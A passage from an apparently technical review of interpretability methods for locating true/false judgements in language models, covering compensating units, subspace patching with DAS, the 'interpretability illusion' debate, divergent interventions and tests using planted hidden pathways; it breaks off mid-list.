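Here "own" is the unit's contribution when the core carries no true/false signal, and γ (gamma) is how much the contribution changes per unit of dose. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, because it contributes more as the core's signal weakens. A unit with a positive γ is a relay, which passes on part of the core's signal. For a neuron in layer 31 of Mistral, own is −0.39 and γ is −0.40. The line gives contributions of −0.79 at dose +1, −0.39 at 0 and +0.01 at −1. The measured contributions average −0.76 at dose +1 and +0.04 at −1.

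Because γ describes how one unit's effect depends on another's state, it is closely related to the interaction effects that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found within patching scores.

### Results in the four models

The researchers fitted each line to the contributions at doses +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at +½ and −½. The last column of the table gives the R² of those predictions, the share of the variance that the lines explain.

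| Model | Core neurons | Fall in total effect when the core is exchanged | Later units tested | Counterweights | Relays | Held-out R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 52.7% | 20 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 53.9% | 22 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 54.9% | 16 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 56.6% | 23 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 |

Of the 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The fit depends on letting "own" differ between true and false statements. With a single value for both, the held-out R² for Mistral was −0.41, which is worse than always predicting the average.

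The size of the compensation varies widely between models. At a dose of −1, the Gemma neuron in layer 38 restored 17% of the margin that the swap had removed on true statements and 25% on false ones. The strongest compensating component in Llama raised the margin, which had fallen by about 2, by only about 0.07.

Rescaling by the final normalisation step explains little of this. In the three counterweights the researchers checked, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, it accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in contribution. Rescaling also can't turn opposition into support, just as it can't reverse an answer. The low figure is consistent with Rushing and Nanda's larger estimate, because they deleted components, whereas a swap replaces one signal with another.

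The same units compensated in the versions of the models without instruction tuning, so that stage of training did not create them.

### The check on indirect object identification

GPT-2 small offers a fairer test, because other researchers had already chosen and labelled the heads. Ahmad and colleagues treated the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 as the core and made 300 prompt pairs by swapping the two names. Seven of the ten heads in later layers responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head L10H7 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, seven times as steep as the next.

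Two of the other three heads hardly responded. The third, the negative name mover L11H10, responded along a curve. When the researchers held L10H7 fixed along with the core, L11H10's response became a straight line too, so the curve came from L10H7 changing at the same time.

Five of the seven counterweights are heads that the study lists as backup name movers, with slopes between −0.018 and −0.127. A negative slope means only that a unit contributes more when the core weakens, so these heads need not have worked against the right name in the intact model. A backup that already helps a little also has a negative slope. The factual task has similar cases. One direction in Mistral has an own value of +0.30 and a γ of −0.08, so it supports the verdict in the clean run (+0.22) and supports it more after the swap (+0.38). The word "counterweight" therefore covers both erasers and backups that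 were already active, but only erasers fit the description "standing opposition".

### How far the evidence supports standing opposition

Many of the units already oppose the right verdict in the clean run. This is the best evidence for the claim, and earlier work also supports it. In most of the models where Rushing and Nanda examined final-layer neurons, the neurons that compensated most for a deleted head had negative direct effects in the intact model. In Llama-7B, however, only the strongest compensating neuron did.

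Opposition between components is also common in ordinary runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution partly reversed the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they scaled a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

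This supports the general idea more than the particular result. Patrawala and colleagues found the pattern only between adjacent layers, while Llama's strongest counterweight is five layers after its core. They also didn't find it in GPT-2, the family that includes the model in the IOI check.

The straight-line fit is weaker evidence than its R² values make it appear. The predictions at +½ and −½ fall between measured doses, where any smooth curve would do reasonably well. A quadratic curve had about a sixth of the line's squared error, and joining neighbouring measurements had about a quarter. Ahmad and colleagues accept that the test does not favour a line over other smooth shapes. Each point is also an average over hundreds of prompts, so it could change gradually even if a unit switched on suddenly at a different dose on each prompt.

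Beyond −1, where the dose goes further than the partner statement's own activation, the responses level off and most units no longer follow the line. This matters because many of the changes from opposition to support happen there, including 32 of the 40 estimated crossing points outside Llama.

The units were selected by a search for truth-related words, which would miss a backup whose output doesn't resemble such words, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays isn't an estimate for the whole model. The results also come from one factual task, measured at one token.

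The researchers tried to show that γ is a property of the trained network by comparing what the core writes with what each later unit reads. Units whose weights matched the core's more closely tended to have a γ of larger magnitude, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But the match correlated about equally well with the magnitude of the unit's clean effect, at 0.68 to 0.86. The two are hard to separate because the clean effect is own + γ. The match also doesn't indicate whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay.

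### Separating opposition from a reaction to damage

The study does not rule out dormant backups, units that do nothing in the intact model and switch on after a deletion. Gong and colleagues prove that activations and gradients from the intact model, like single deletions, can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. The following experiments could distinguish a dormant backup from an opposing component that is already active in the intact model.

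| Experiment | Standing opponent | Dormant backup |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the unit alone in the clean run | the right answer gains | no effect |
| Strengthen the core's signal beyond +1 | opposition grows | no effect |
| Lower the dose in small steps on a single prompt | contribution changes from the first step | contribution stays at zero until some threshold |

Ahmad and colleagues ran the first experiment but tested no dose above +1. A higher dose wouldn't have to produce unnatural activations. In the invented pair with activations of 3 and 2, a researcher could raise the core to 5, a level that other prompts produce without intervention.

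A unit might also react to any disturbance. To check this, researchers could disrupt other parts of the model equally while leaving the core's signal intact, much as Gong and colleagues did with sets of heads matched to the name movers. A counterweight to the core should respond much less to that disruption.

### Belief or answer word

Llama's core neuron promotes "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false". One of Gemma's does the reverse, promoting "nope" and the Chinese character for "no". The range of words suggests something more general than a single English token, but these are also the words a model would use to answer the question.

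The main experiments can't distinguish between the two possibilities. Every prompt asks for the same labels with the same meanings, and the researchers left out every pair that contained a wrong answer, so the truth of the statement, the model's judgement and the answer word always agree. However, *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) notes that a model's predictions sometimes disagree with the truth value encoded in its internal states.

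In a better-designed side experiment, Ahmad and colleagues trained a perturbation on prompts with random letters as labels, where each letter meant "true" in some prompts and "false" in others. They then applied it at double strength to the ordinary true/false prompts. It reversed the average verdict on both true and false statements in Qwen, only on false statements in Llama and Gemma, and on neither in Mistral. So the verdict, at least in Qwen, seems to depend partly on something that doesn't require the words "true" and "false". But the perturbation could act at every layer, so its success doesn't show that the core neurons carry that information.

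Effects on a wider range of questions would not settle the matter either. *Truth Neurons* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) identified neurons using TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Suppressing those neurons lowered performance on that benchmark and on others. This makes it less likely that the neurons matter for only one dataset, but the drop could come from damage to abilities the benchmarks share.

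A more direct test would vary the core's dose in the crossed design, under both label rules. If a core neuron only writes "true", changing its dose should have little effect on the choice between A and B. If it carries a truth judgement that later layers use, weakening that judgement on a true statement should shift the model's choice towards B when A means true, and towards A when A means false.

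## Geometry of subspace patching: how a patch can work through a dormant pathway

The one or two core neurons in the graded experiments accounted for only part of each model's true/false verdict. If a verdict depends on many neurons, patching them one at a time will miss most of the effect, while patching the whole state also replaces everything else in it. Subspace patching is meant to avoid both problems by patching only chosen directions. But patching a direction can change the output as intended even if the model doesn't use that direction for the task.

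### Patching along one direction

A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and a single neuron is a special case. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models encode features as directions, or as subspaces spanned by several directions. A model might then encode a truth judgement as a direction that combines hundreds of neurons, each of which also contributes to other features.

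Let *h* be the state in the run that receives the patch, *h′* the stored state from the other run, and *v* a vector of length 1. Patching along *v* gives

patched state = *h* + (*v*·*h′* − *v*·*h*) *v*.

The dot product *v*·*h* measures how far *h* extends along *v*. The patch sets this number to its value in the other run and leaves everything perpendicular to *v* unchanged. To patch a subspace, researchers do the same for several mutually perpendicular vectors. If they use as many vectors as the state has coordinates, they patch the whole state.

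Researchers can choose *v* from the states alone, for example by subtracting the average state on false statements from the average on true ones. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead trains *v* on the effect of the patch:

1. Write the hypothesis as a small algorithm, such as "decide whether the statement is true, then apply the label rule", and pick the variable to look for, here the truth value.
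2. Choose a place in the model and start with an arbitrary direction *v*.
3. Take two prompts and patch along *v* from one run into the other.
4. Work out what the algorithm would answer if its truth value came from one prompt and everything else from the other.
5. Adjust *v* by gradient descent so that the patched model gives that answer more strongly. The model's own weights stay fixed.
6. Repeat over many pairs, then test *v* on new ones.

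The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of test patches after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Both the training and this score depend only on the model's output, so they can't show whether the patched information passes through the pathway the model normally uses.

### How two unrelated directions combine

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can go wrong. A patch along *v* can work only if the two runs differ along *v* and later computation responds to a change along *v*. In a direction that truly carries a feature, the same variation meets both conditions. But *v* can also meet them by combining two directions that have nothing to do with each other:

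- a disconnected direction *d*, along which the two runs differ but which later computation doesn't read
- a dormant direction *m*, which later computation reads but along which the two runs don't differ.

Let *d* and *m* be perpendicular and of length 1, and let *v* = (*d* + *m*)/√2 mix them equally. Write Δ for the difference between the two runs along *d*, so that Δ = *d*·*h′* − *d*·*h*. The runs don't differ along *m*, so their difference along *v* is Δ/√2. Putting this into the patching formula gives

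patched state = *h* + (Δ/√2)(*d* + *m*)/√2 = *h* + (Δ/2) *d* + (Δ/2) *m*.

The change along *d* has no effect on later layers, but the change along *m* does. The patch turns a difference along *d* into a change half as large along *m*, a direction in which the activations had not varied.

The effect is largest when the two directions have equal weight. If *v* = cos(α) *d* + sin(α) *m*, the patch moves the activation along *m* by Δ cos(α) sin(α). The cosine determines how much of the difference *v* captures, and the sine determines how much of that becomes movement along *m*. Their product peaks at 45 degrees, where it is one half.

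In a two-dimensional example, suppose the receiving state is (1, 0) and the stored state is (2, 0), so the state changes by (1, 0). The output weights are (0, 1), so the output equals the second coordinate.

| What the researcher patches | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0) | 0 |
| the whole state | (2, 0) | 0 |
| the first coordinate (disconnected) | (2, 0) | 0 |
| the second coordinate (dormant) | (1, 0) | 0 |
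| the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 | (1.5, 0.5) | ½ |
| the opposite diagonal (1, −1)/√2 | (1.5, −0.5) | −½ |

Suppose the first coordinate encodes whether a statement is true, and a higher output favours TRUE. DAS would find the diagonal, which could mislead a researcher into concluding that this component passes the truth judgement on. Swapping the component's whole state has no effect, so it passes no information on in the intact model.

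The last two rows allow another reading. The two diagonals are perpendicular and together span the plane, so the effects of patching along each add up to the effect of patching the whole state, which is 0. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that this additivity holds approximately in any network. One could therefore say that the component contains two signals that normally cancel, and that patching along one diagonal separates them. The algebra fits both readings equally well.

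### The indirect object experiment

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, where the S-inhibition heads (in layers 7 and 8) signal which name position the name movers should avoid. The researchers patched between prompts that differ only in the order of the first two names, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same prompt beginning "Then, John and Mary". The right answer is "Mary" in both, but the position to avoid changes, so a patch that transfers the position should send the name movers to the wrong name.

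They trained DAS directions at the last token, both in the hidden neurons of the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task, and in the residual stream just after that layer. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference as a percentage of its original value. A fall of more than 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name. The last column gives the share of prompts on which the model predicts the wrong name.

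| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: whole state | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP: DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: disconnected part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: DAS direction without the part that name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

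Patching one direction in the MLP nearly halves the logit difference, although patching the entire MLP state slightly increases it. The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons, and its output matrix turns their activations into a vector of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden state have no effect on the output. The researchers could therefore split the direction exactly into a disconnected part, which lies in those dimensions, and a connected part, which affects the output. Removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the patch's effect. The two parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the theory predicts. The disconnected part also separates the two name orders much better than the connected part does.

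The test prompts used new names, objects, places and sentence templates, so memorised names can't explain the result. The result also doesn't depend on patching a single dimension. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace in the same MLP lowered the logit difference by 62%, but by only 17% once the researchers separated the disconnected parts from the rest.

Another experiment suggests that the effect hardly depends on what the MLP has learned. Makelov and colleagues fed the same inputs to an MLP with random weights, trained a direction in its hidden state, patched along that direction, and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This lowered the logit difference more than patching along the direction in the real MLP did.

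They therefore expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components when one passes a feature to the other through the residual stream. The MLP receives the feature as input, and its hidden state usually still separates the feature's values, which provides the disconnected direction. The output matrix can write in any direction of the residual stream, including the one that the later component reads, which provides the dormant direction. The claim about the output matrix is close to a mathematical certainty, but the claim about the hidden state depends on the MLP's nonlinear step preserving enough of the geometry, which held well in every layer of GPT-2 small except the first.

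### The direction they accept

The DAS direction in the residual stream also has a large effect, but Makelov and colleagues regard it as a real carrier of the position information. They offer four kinds of evidence beyond the score:

- The effect hardly depends on a disconnected part. The later layers as a whole read every dimension of the residual stream, so the researchers used the 192 dimensions that the three name movers read when deciding where to attend. Removing the rest of the direction lowered its effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%.
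- An independent method gives a similar direction. The researchers used gradients to calculate which change in the stream would most shift the name movers' attention between the two names. The result had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the DAS direction, against about 0.03 for two random directions.
- The expected components write to it. Of all the attention heads, only the S-inhibition heads wrote a different amount along this direction depending on the order of the names.
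- No route at the last token bypasses the residual stream, whereas information can pass around an MLP.

The third item is the most informative because it concerns what the model does without intervention. The direction in the MLP fails the equivalent test, because in ordinary runs the MLP's output varies only weakly with name order along the direction that the name movers use, and it varies strongly only after the patch. All of this evidence relies on earlier work by Wang and colleagues, who identified the heads on either side.

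### Factual recall and rank-one editing

Makelov and colleagues ran a similar experiment on facts in GPT-2 XL, using 40 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". For each pair, they trained one direction in an MLP at the subject's last token to change the model's answer, for example from "Paris" to "Rome". The patches often succeeded, but patching the whole MLP state, or only the part of the direction that the output matrix reads, had almost no effect.

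Such patches are closely related to a method for editing facts. Rank-one model editing (ROME), from Meng and colleagues' *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, changes an MLP's output matrix *W* to

*W′* = *W* + *ab*ᵀ.

A rank-one edit adds (*b*·*x*) *a* to the MLP's output on a hidden state *x*. The vector *b* determines which subjects trigger the change, and *a* pushes the model towards the new answer. A patch along *v* also adds a multiple of a fixed vector, *Wv*, to the output. If *a* equals the patch's full contribution, (*v*·*h′* − *v*·*h*) *Wv*, and *b*·*h* = 1, the edit and the patch have identical effects at that token.

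In the two-dimensional example, *W* is (0, 1) and the patch along the diagonal raises the output by ½. Choosing *a* = ½ and *b* = (1, 0) gives *W′* = (½, 1). On the original state (1, 0), the edited output is also ½. The edit makes the output depend on a coordinate that previously had no effect on it, even though the component contributed nothing to the answer before the edit.

Makelov and colleagues found that replacing a patch with an edit made little difference to the answers, although an edit stays in place and acts on every token while a patch acts once. They also did the reverse, approximating ROME edits by intervening on one direction, and the results matched closely in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. When they removed the disconnected part of those directions, the interventions achieved less than 0.1% of the possible rise in the new answer's probability.

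This could explain why ROME also works in layers that don't appear to store the fact, as *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) observed. That result was puzzling because Meng and colleagues had used patching to locate facts before editing them, which suggests that edits should work best where patching finds the fact. If an edit can create a new path from any MLP that responds to the subject, its success is weak evidence of where the fact was before. Layers 20 to 35 fit this explanation well, since they come after the layers where Meng and colleagues had found the largest patching effects.

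The same applies to judgements of truth. If a researcher edits one layer and the model then calls "Toronto is in Canada" false, the edit shows that this layer can be made to control the verdict, but the layer may not have carried the verdict before. The experiments on ROME mainly measured whether the new answer became more probable. They didn't test whether the model's answers about related facts changed to match, as one would expect if the edit had altered a belief.

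### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the mathematics but reject the word "illusion". They mainly argue that real representations can also have disconnected parts. The inputs determine how a component's state varies, while the next weight matrix determines which parts of that variation affect later computation, and the two need not match. A direction that includes some variation with no later effect may therefore still be a good description of what the component represents.

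Makelov and colleagues designed a toy network that turns an input *x* into three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which is *x*. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and the third carries the input. Suppose *x* is 1 in the run being patched and 5 in the run that supplies the patch. Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the mixture (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5 because the patch has raised the dormant unit from 0 to 2.

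Makelov and colleagues consider the third unit genuine and the mixture illusory. Wu and colleagues apply the illusion test to the third unit. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching only the first part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. This keeps 20% of the effect, so the genuine direction fails the test.

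That figure depends on the length of the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is less than the length of 1 that the patching formula requires. Rescaling the vector to length 1 gives the state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the whole effect returns. (Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the third unit look even more illusory, but it makes the unit look less so.) However, the network's single output depends on only one direction, so after rescaling, every direction with any readable part passes the test, including the illusory mixture. Removing the disconnected part therefore can't by itself distinguish a genuine direction from an illusory one.

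The toy network also has no privileged set of axes. Makelov and colleagues show in an appendix that, after a rotation of the hidden layer, the supposedly illusory direction carries the input, and the other two axes become one disconnected direction and one dormant one. Wu and colleagues compare this to computing *x* − *x* + *x*, which copies the input in two ways, and an analyst could call either one the real one.

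They criticize the experiments too. The direction in the MLP changed the predicted name on only 4.2% of prompts, and on about 4% in their own replication, compared with 70% in the residual stream. They regard 4% as a failure to find any structure. They also object to measuring success by a fall in the logit difference, because lowering a probability from 50.5% to 50.25% cuts that difference by about 50% but leaves the answer the same. In the factual experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Such a direction may encode only "give the other prompt's answer".

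The objection about facts is sound if the aim is to find a representation, since a representation of location should work for landmarks outside the training pair. It matters less for the link with ROME, which also changes one fact at a time. The objection about the logit difference is weaker for GPT-2 small, whose average logit difference on the test prompts is about 3.3. A fall of 46.7% is therefore roughly 1.5 logits, far more than in the example with probabilities. Makelov and colleagues had also argued that one component shouldn't be expected to reverse the answer alone, because several heads write and read the position signal.

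### What the two sides disagree about

Makelov and colleagues discuss several of these objections in their own paper. They admit that they have no definition of the true explanation against which to call another one illusory, and that they can't rule out two signals inside the MLP that cancel. They give three reasons to doubt it:

- A direction with the same kind of effect exists even when the MLP's weights are random.
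- Strong signals that cancel almost exactly are unlikely to be common.
- If every such direction were genuine, nearly every MLP between two communicating components would take part in the task, whereas researchers have usually found that only a few components do.

They reply to the objection about the choice of axes that, in a transformer, the rotation would have to mix an MLP's hidden state with the residual stream that bypasses it. They consider the boundaries between components meaningful because attention heads and MLPs tend to perform different functions.

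The second reason is the weakest, because copy suppression and the true/false experiments showed that components can oppose each other. But those components are active in ordinary runs, and researchers can measure what each one writes. By contrast, two halves of a single MLP state that always cancel don't affect the MLP's output until someone intervenes.

Both sides agree that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to the position signal in GPT-2 small. They disagree about whether an effect outside the model's usual pathway can still reveal a representation. Wu and colleagues think an explanation should predict how the network responds to interventions, so they treat an unexpected response as a discovery about the network's structure. Makelov and colleagues want an explanation to describe the route information takes when the model runs without intervention.

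A dormant pathway may be enough for a researcher who wants to control a model's verdicts, as long as it works reliably. But a component that carries a belief has to carry a judgement that the model uses in runs without patching. If patching a direction in an MLP turns FALSE into TRUE, the later layers evidently respond to the signal that the patch creates, but the MLP may never send them that signal in ordinary runs. Researchers can study whether it does by measuring what the MLP writes in those runs or by training models with planted pathways.

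### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

In the IOI example, the disconnected and dormant directions concern the same feature, but a patch can also combine directions for two different features, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. In their thought experiment, they add a neuron to a language model that encodes whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. Patching along a direction halfway between this neuron's direction and the one that controls singular and plural verbs can still make it look as if gender determined the choice between "is" and "are". The model regularly uses the verb direction for grammatical number, so that direction isn't dormant. They report that DAS found such features in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps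 only slightly more flexible than rotations.

The same thing could happen in a study of truth if one direction encodes the city and another controls the answer. A trained combination of the two might make the city appear to determine the answer, even if the model compares the city with the country elsewhere.

More flexible methods make the problem much worse. DAS rotates a state, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates it back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) treats the rotation as one example of an alignment map, which can be any reversible transformation. The paper proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it if the map can be as complicated as necessary. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different hidden states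 and that, for every possible answer, each layer has some hidden state that leads to it. A sufficiently complicated map can then work much like a lookup table, identifying the two inputs from their states and producing a state that leads to whatever answer the algorithm requires.

They tested how easily such maps can be learned on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, using Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one internal variable, the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Rotations came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's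 own.

That contrast favours linear maps, but the researchers say they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. An analysis that allows only linear maps could miss a judgement that the model encodes nonlinearly, while one that allows any map could find a judgement in a model that has none. The researchers call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and advise using linear maps where there is reason to think the feature is linear. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends a similar practice, noting that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable nonlinearly. The lack of examples is weak evidence against nonlinear encoding, because most searches have used linear methods.

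Testing on new material gives some protection. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their nonlinear map scored poorly on the new names. A comparable test for truth would train the map on statements about cities and apply it to comparisons of numbers. Success would make a lookup table unlikely. It wouldn't rule out a dormant pathway, because the direction in GPT-2's MLP worked through one and still worked on new names and templates.

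## Validation experiments: does a learned subspace use the model's own computation?

High accuracy on new prompts doesn't show whether a trained direction works through the model's usual pathway. To find out, researchers have measured how unusual the patched states are, planted hidden pathways they can switch off, and compared learned patches with patches of the whole state.

### How far interventions move a state from its natural distribution

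A patch combines parts of two states, and the model may never produce that combination on ordinary inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call such a patched state divergent and use simple geometry to show how easily one arises. Suppose that the natural states fill a disc of radius *r* around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (*r*, 0) and the second from (0, *r*), both on the disc's edge, gives (*r*, *r*), which is 1.41*r* from the centre and so outside the disc. Combining coordinates in this way can produce a point outside any convex shape except a box with its sides parallel to the coordinate axes.

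Grant and colleagues then measured divergence for three common methods in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The first adds the difference between two class averages to a state. The second replaces a state with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a state as a combination of a few features. The third is a version of DAS. They compared the resulting states with natural ones using earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. All three methods produced states further from the natural ones than a second natural sample was. The researchers point out that some divergence has no effect on the result, so conclusions drawn from these methods aren't necessarily wrong.

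### Harmless and pernicious divergence

If a patch adds a vector *v* that the next weight matrix *W* maps to zero, then *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*, and the patched state's divergence from natural activations is harmless to any claim about what *W* computes from the state. Divergence can be harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention. A hidden pathway undermines the claim that the model normally uses a direction, but not the claim that the direction can control the output.

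A small network by Grant and colleagues illustrates a hidden pathway. It reads a state (*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃, *h*₄) with three units, each of which outputs 0 if its sum is negative:

- unit 1: 0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5
- unit 2: *h*₂ − 0.5
- unit 3: *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄

The network adds the three outputs and assigns the input to class A if the total is above 0 and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to a B state should change that state's class to A.

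| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after the patch: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the patch: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches succeed, but the first works entirely through unit 3. That unit is inactive for all four natural states, so the patch's success is no evidence of how the network normally recognises an A.

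Grant and colleagues suggest checking a patch by moving the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural A states and seeing whether the effect survives. Here that mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), whose total is 0, so the effect disappears. However, the second patched state moves to the same point and loses its effect too, although it worked through a unit that natural A states also use. The check fails to separate the two because the average of the two A states isn't classified as an A. Losing the effect is therefore a reason to suspect that a patch used a hidden pathway, but it doesn't prove it.

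A patch can also give the expected answer and still leave the network in an altered state. In an extended version of the example, a later layer also receives a signal from the context. When this signal is weak, the network classifies the patched state as A. A somewhat stronger signal moves the patched state into a third class, C, although no unpatched state would change class at that strength. A researcher who tested only the context with the weak signal would miss this.

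### A penalty on divergence

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a counterfactual latent loss to the training of DAS. For each patch, they collect natural states that have the values the patched state is supposed to have, and average them into a target. The loss is half the squared distance between the patched state and the target, minus half their cosine similarity.

In a DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-family model, giving this loss a small weight reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In an artificial classification task, a version that applies the loss only to the patched subspace reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% with or without it. The directions it found also worked better on held-out classes. Across 30 training runs, greater divergence was correlated with lower accuracy on these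 classes (R² = 0.73). The runs used three different combinations of losses, however, so the correlation may partly reflect the choice of loss.

The penalty treats harmful and harmless divergence alike. Grant and colleagues say that it lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not eliminate them, and that they have no general method for telling which divergence is harmful. Such a method is difficult to develop in an ordinary model because nobody knows which successful patches worked for the wrong reason.

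### Planting pathways with a known effect

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created cases in which they did know. They took four pretrained models (Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 small), planted hidden pathways in each, and made sure that none of these pathways became active on any benchmark prompt. A pathway goes in as follows:

1. Choose an MLP layer two or four layers after the one that will receive the patch, and a direction *u* in that MLP's input *x* at the last token.
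2. Run all the benchmark prompts and record the highest value of *u*·*x*.
3. Add a unit with the output max(0, *u*·*x* − *b*), where the threshold *b* is slightly above that highest value.
4. Connect the unit to the output, so that going past the natural maximum by one standard deviation can move the logit difference by about 3.

For example, suppose *u*·*x* never exceeds 6 on the benchmark prompts and *b* is 6.2. The unit then outputs 0 on all of them, and the model behaves exactly as before. A patch that pushes *u*·*x* to 7.2 makes the unit output 1.

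Each modified model received 24 such units. Half respond to directions along which natural inputs vary widely, so an exaggerated natural change can activate them. The other half respond to directions with very little natural variation, like the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described. There were four versions of the pathways, which differ in where the units send their output:

- silent: new units that write directly to the output
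- hijack: one existing neuron
- distributed: 64 existing neurons
- in-range: 128 existing neurons, each held within its natural range.

In the first three versions, individual units take values they don't have in natural runs, so these pathways are "unit-visible". In the in-range version, every neuron has a value it could have naturally, and only the combination is unusual.

The labels come from running each intervention twice, once with the pathways on and once with them off. A wrong-mechanism success is a patch that produces the intended answer only with the pathways on. Liu and Chen also call an intervention pathway-dominated if the pathways supply more than half of its margin, which is the logit difference in favour of the new answer. Suppose the margin is 3 with the pathways on. If it is −1 with them off, both labels apply. If it is 1 with them off, the pathways supplied two thirds of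 the margin, but the patch still succeeds without them, so it is only pathway-dominated.

The experiments used two tasks. In the subject–verb agreement task, the model continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". In the gender task, it continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The experiments included about 1.4 million interventions, among them whole-state patches, mean differences scaled by a factor of up to five, and several kinds of DAS.

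### Distance at the patched location is a poor guide

Liu and Chen tested whether pernicious patches can be identified by how far each patched state lies from the natural ones. They measured the distance to the nearest natural state and the distance to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest (local PCA). They scored each measure by its AUC, which here is the chance that a patch that succeeds through the wrong mechanism lies further away than a genuine success.

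On the gender task, the AUCs were worse than chance in every model, between 0.21 and 0.46, because patches that succeeded through a planted pathway were usually closer to the natural states than patches that succeeded without one. On the agreement task, neither measure exceeded 0.62. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can be enough to alter the decision through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger change.

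Local PCA did better at identifying pathway-dominated cases when Liu and Chen included interventions that failed to change the answer, with AUCs of 0.53 to 0.84. But researchers draw their conclusions from successful patches. A test from Grant and colleagues adds the unusual part of a patched state to natural states and checks whether the output changes. Its AUC ranged from 0.23 to 0.87 among successful patches. These results weaken the case for reducing distance as a general remedy, although Liu and Chen did not test the counterfactual latent loss.

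### The clamping test

Liu and Chen therefore look at what happens after the patch. Their measure, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), doesn't use the labels:

1. Collect natural runs that give the same answer as the patched run, and record the range of each later MLP neuron at the last token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
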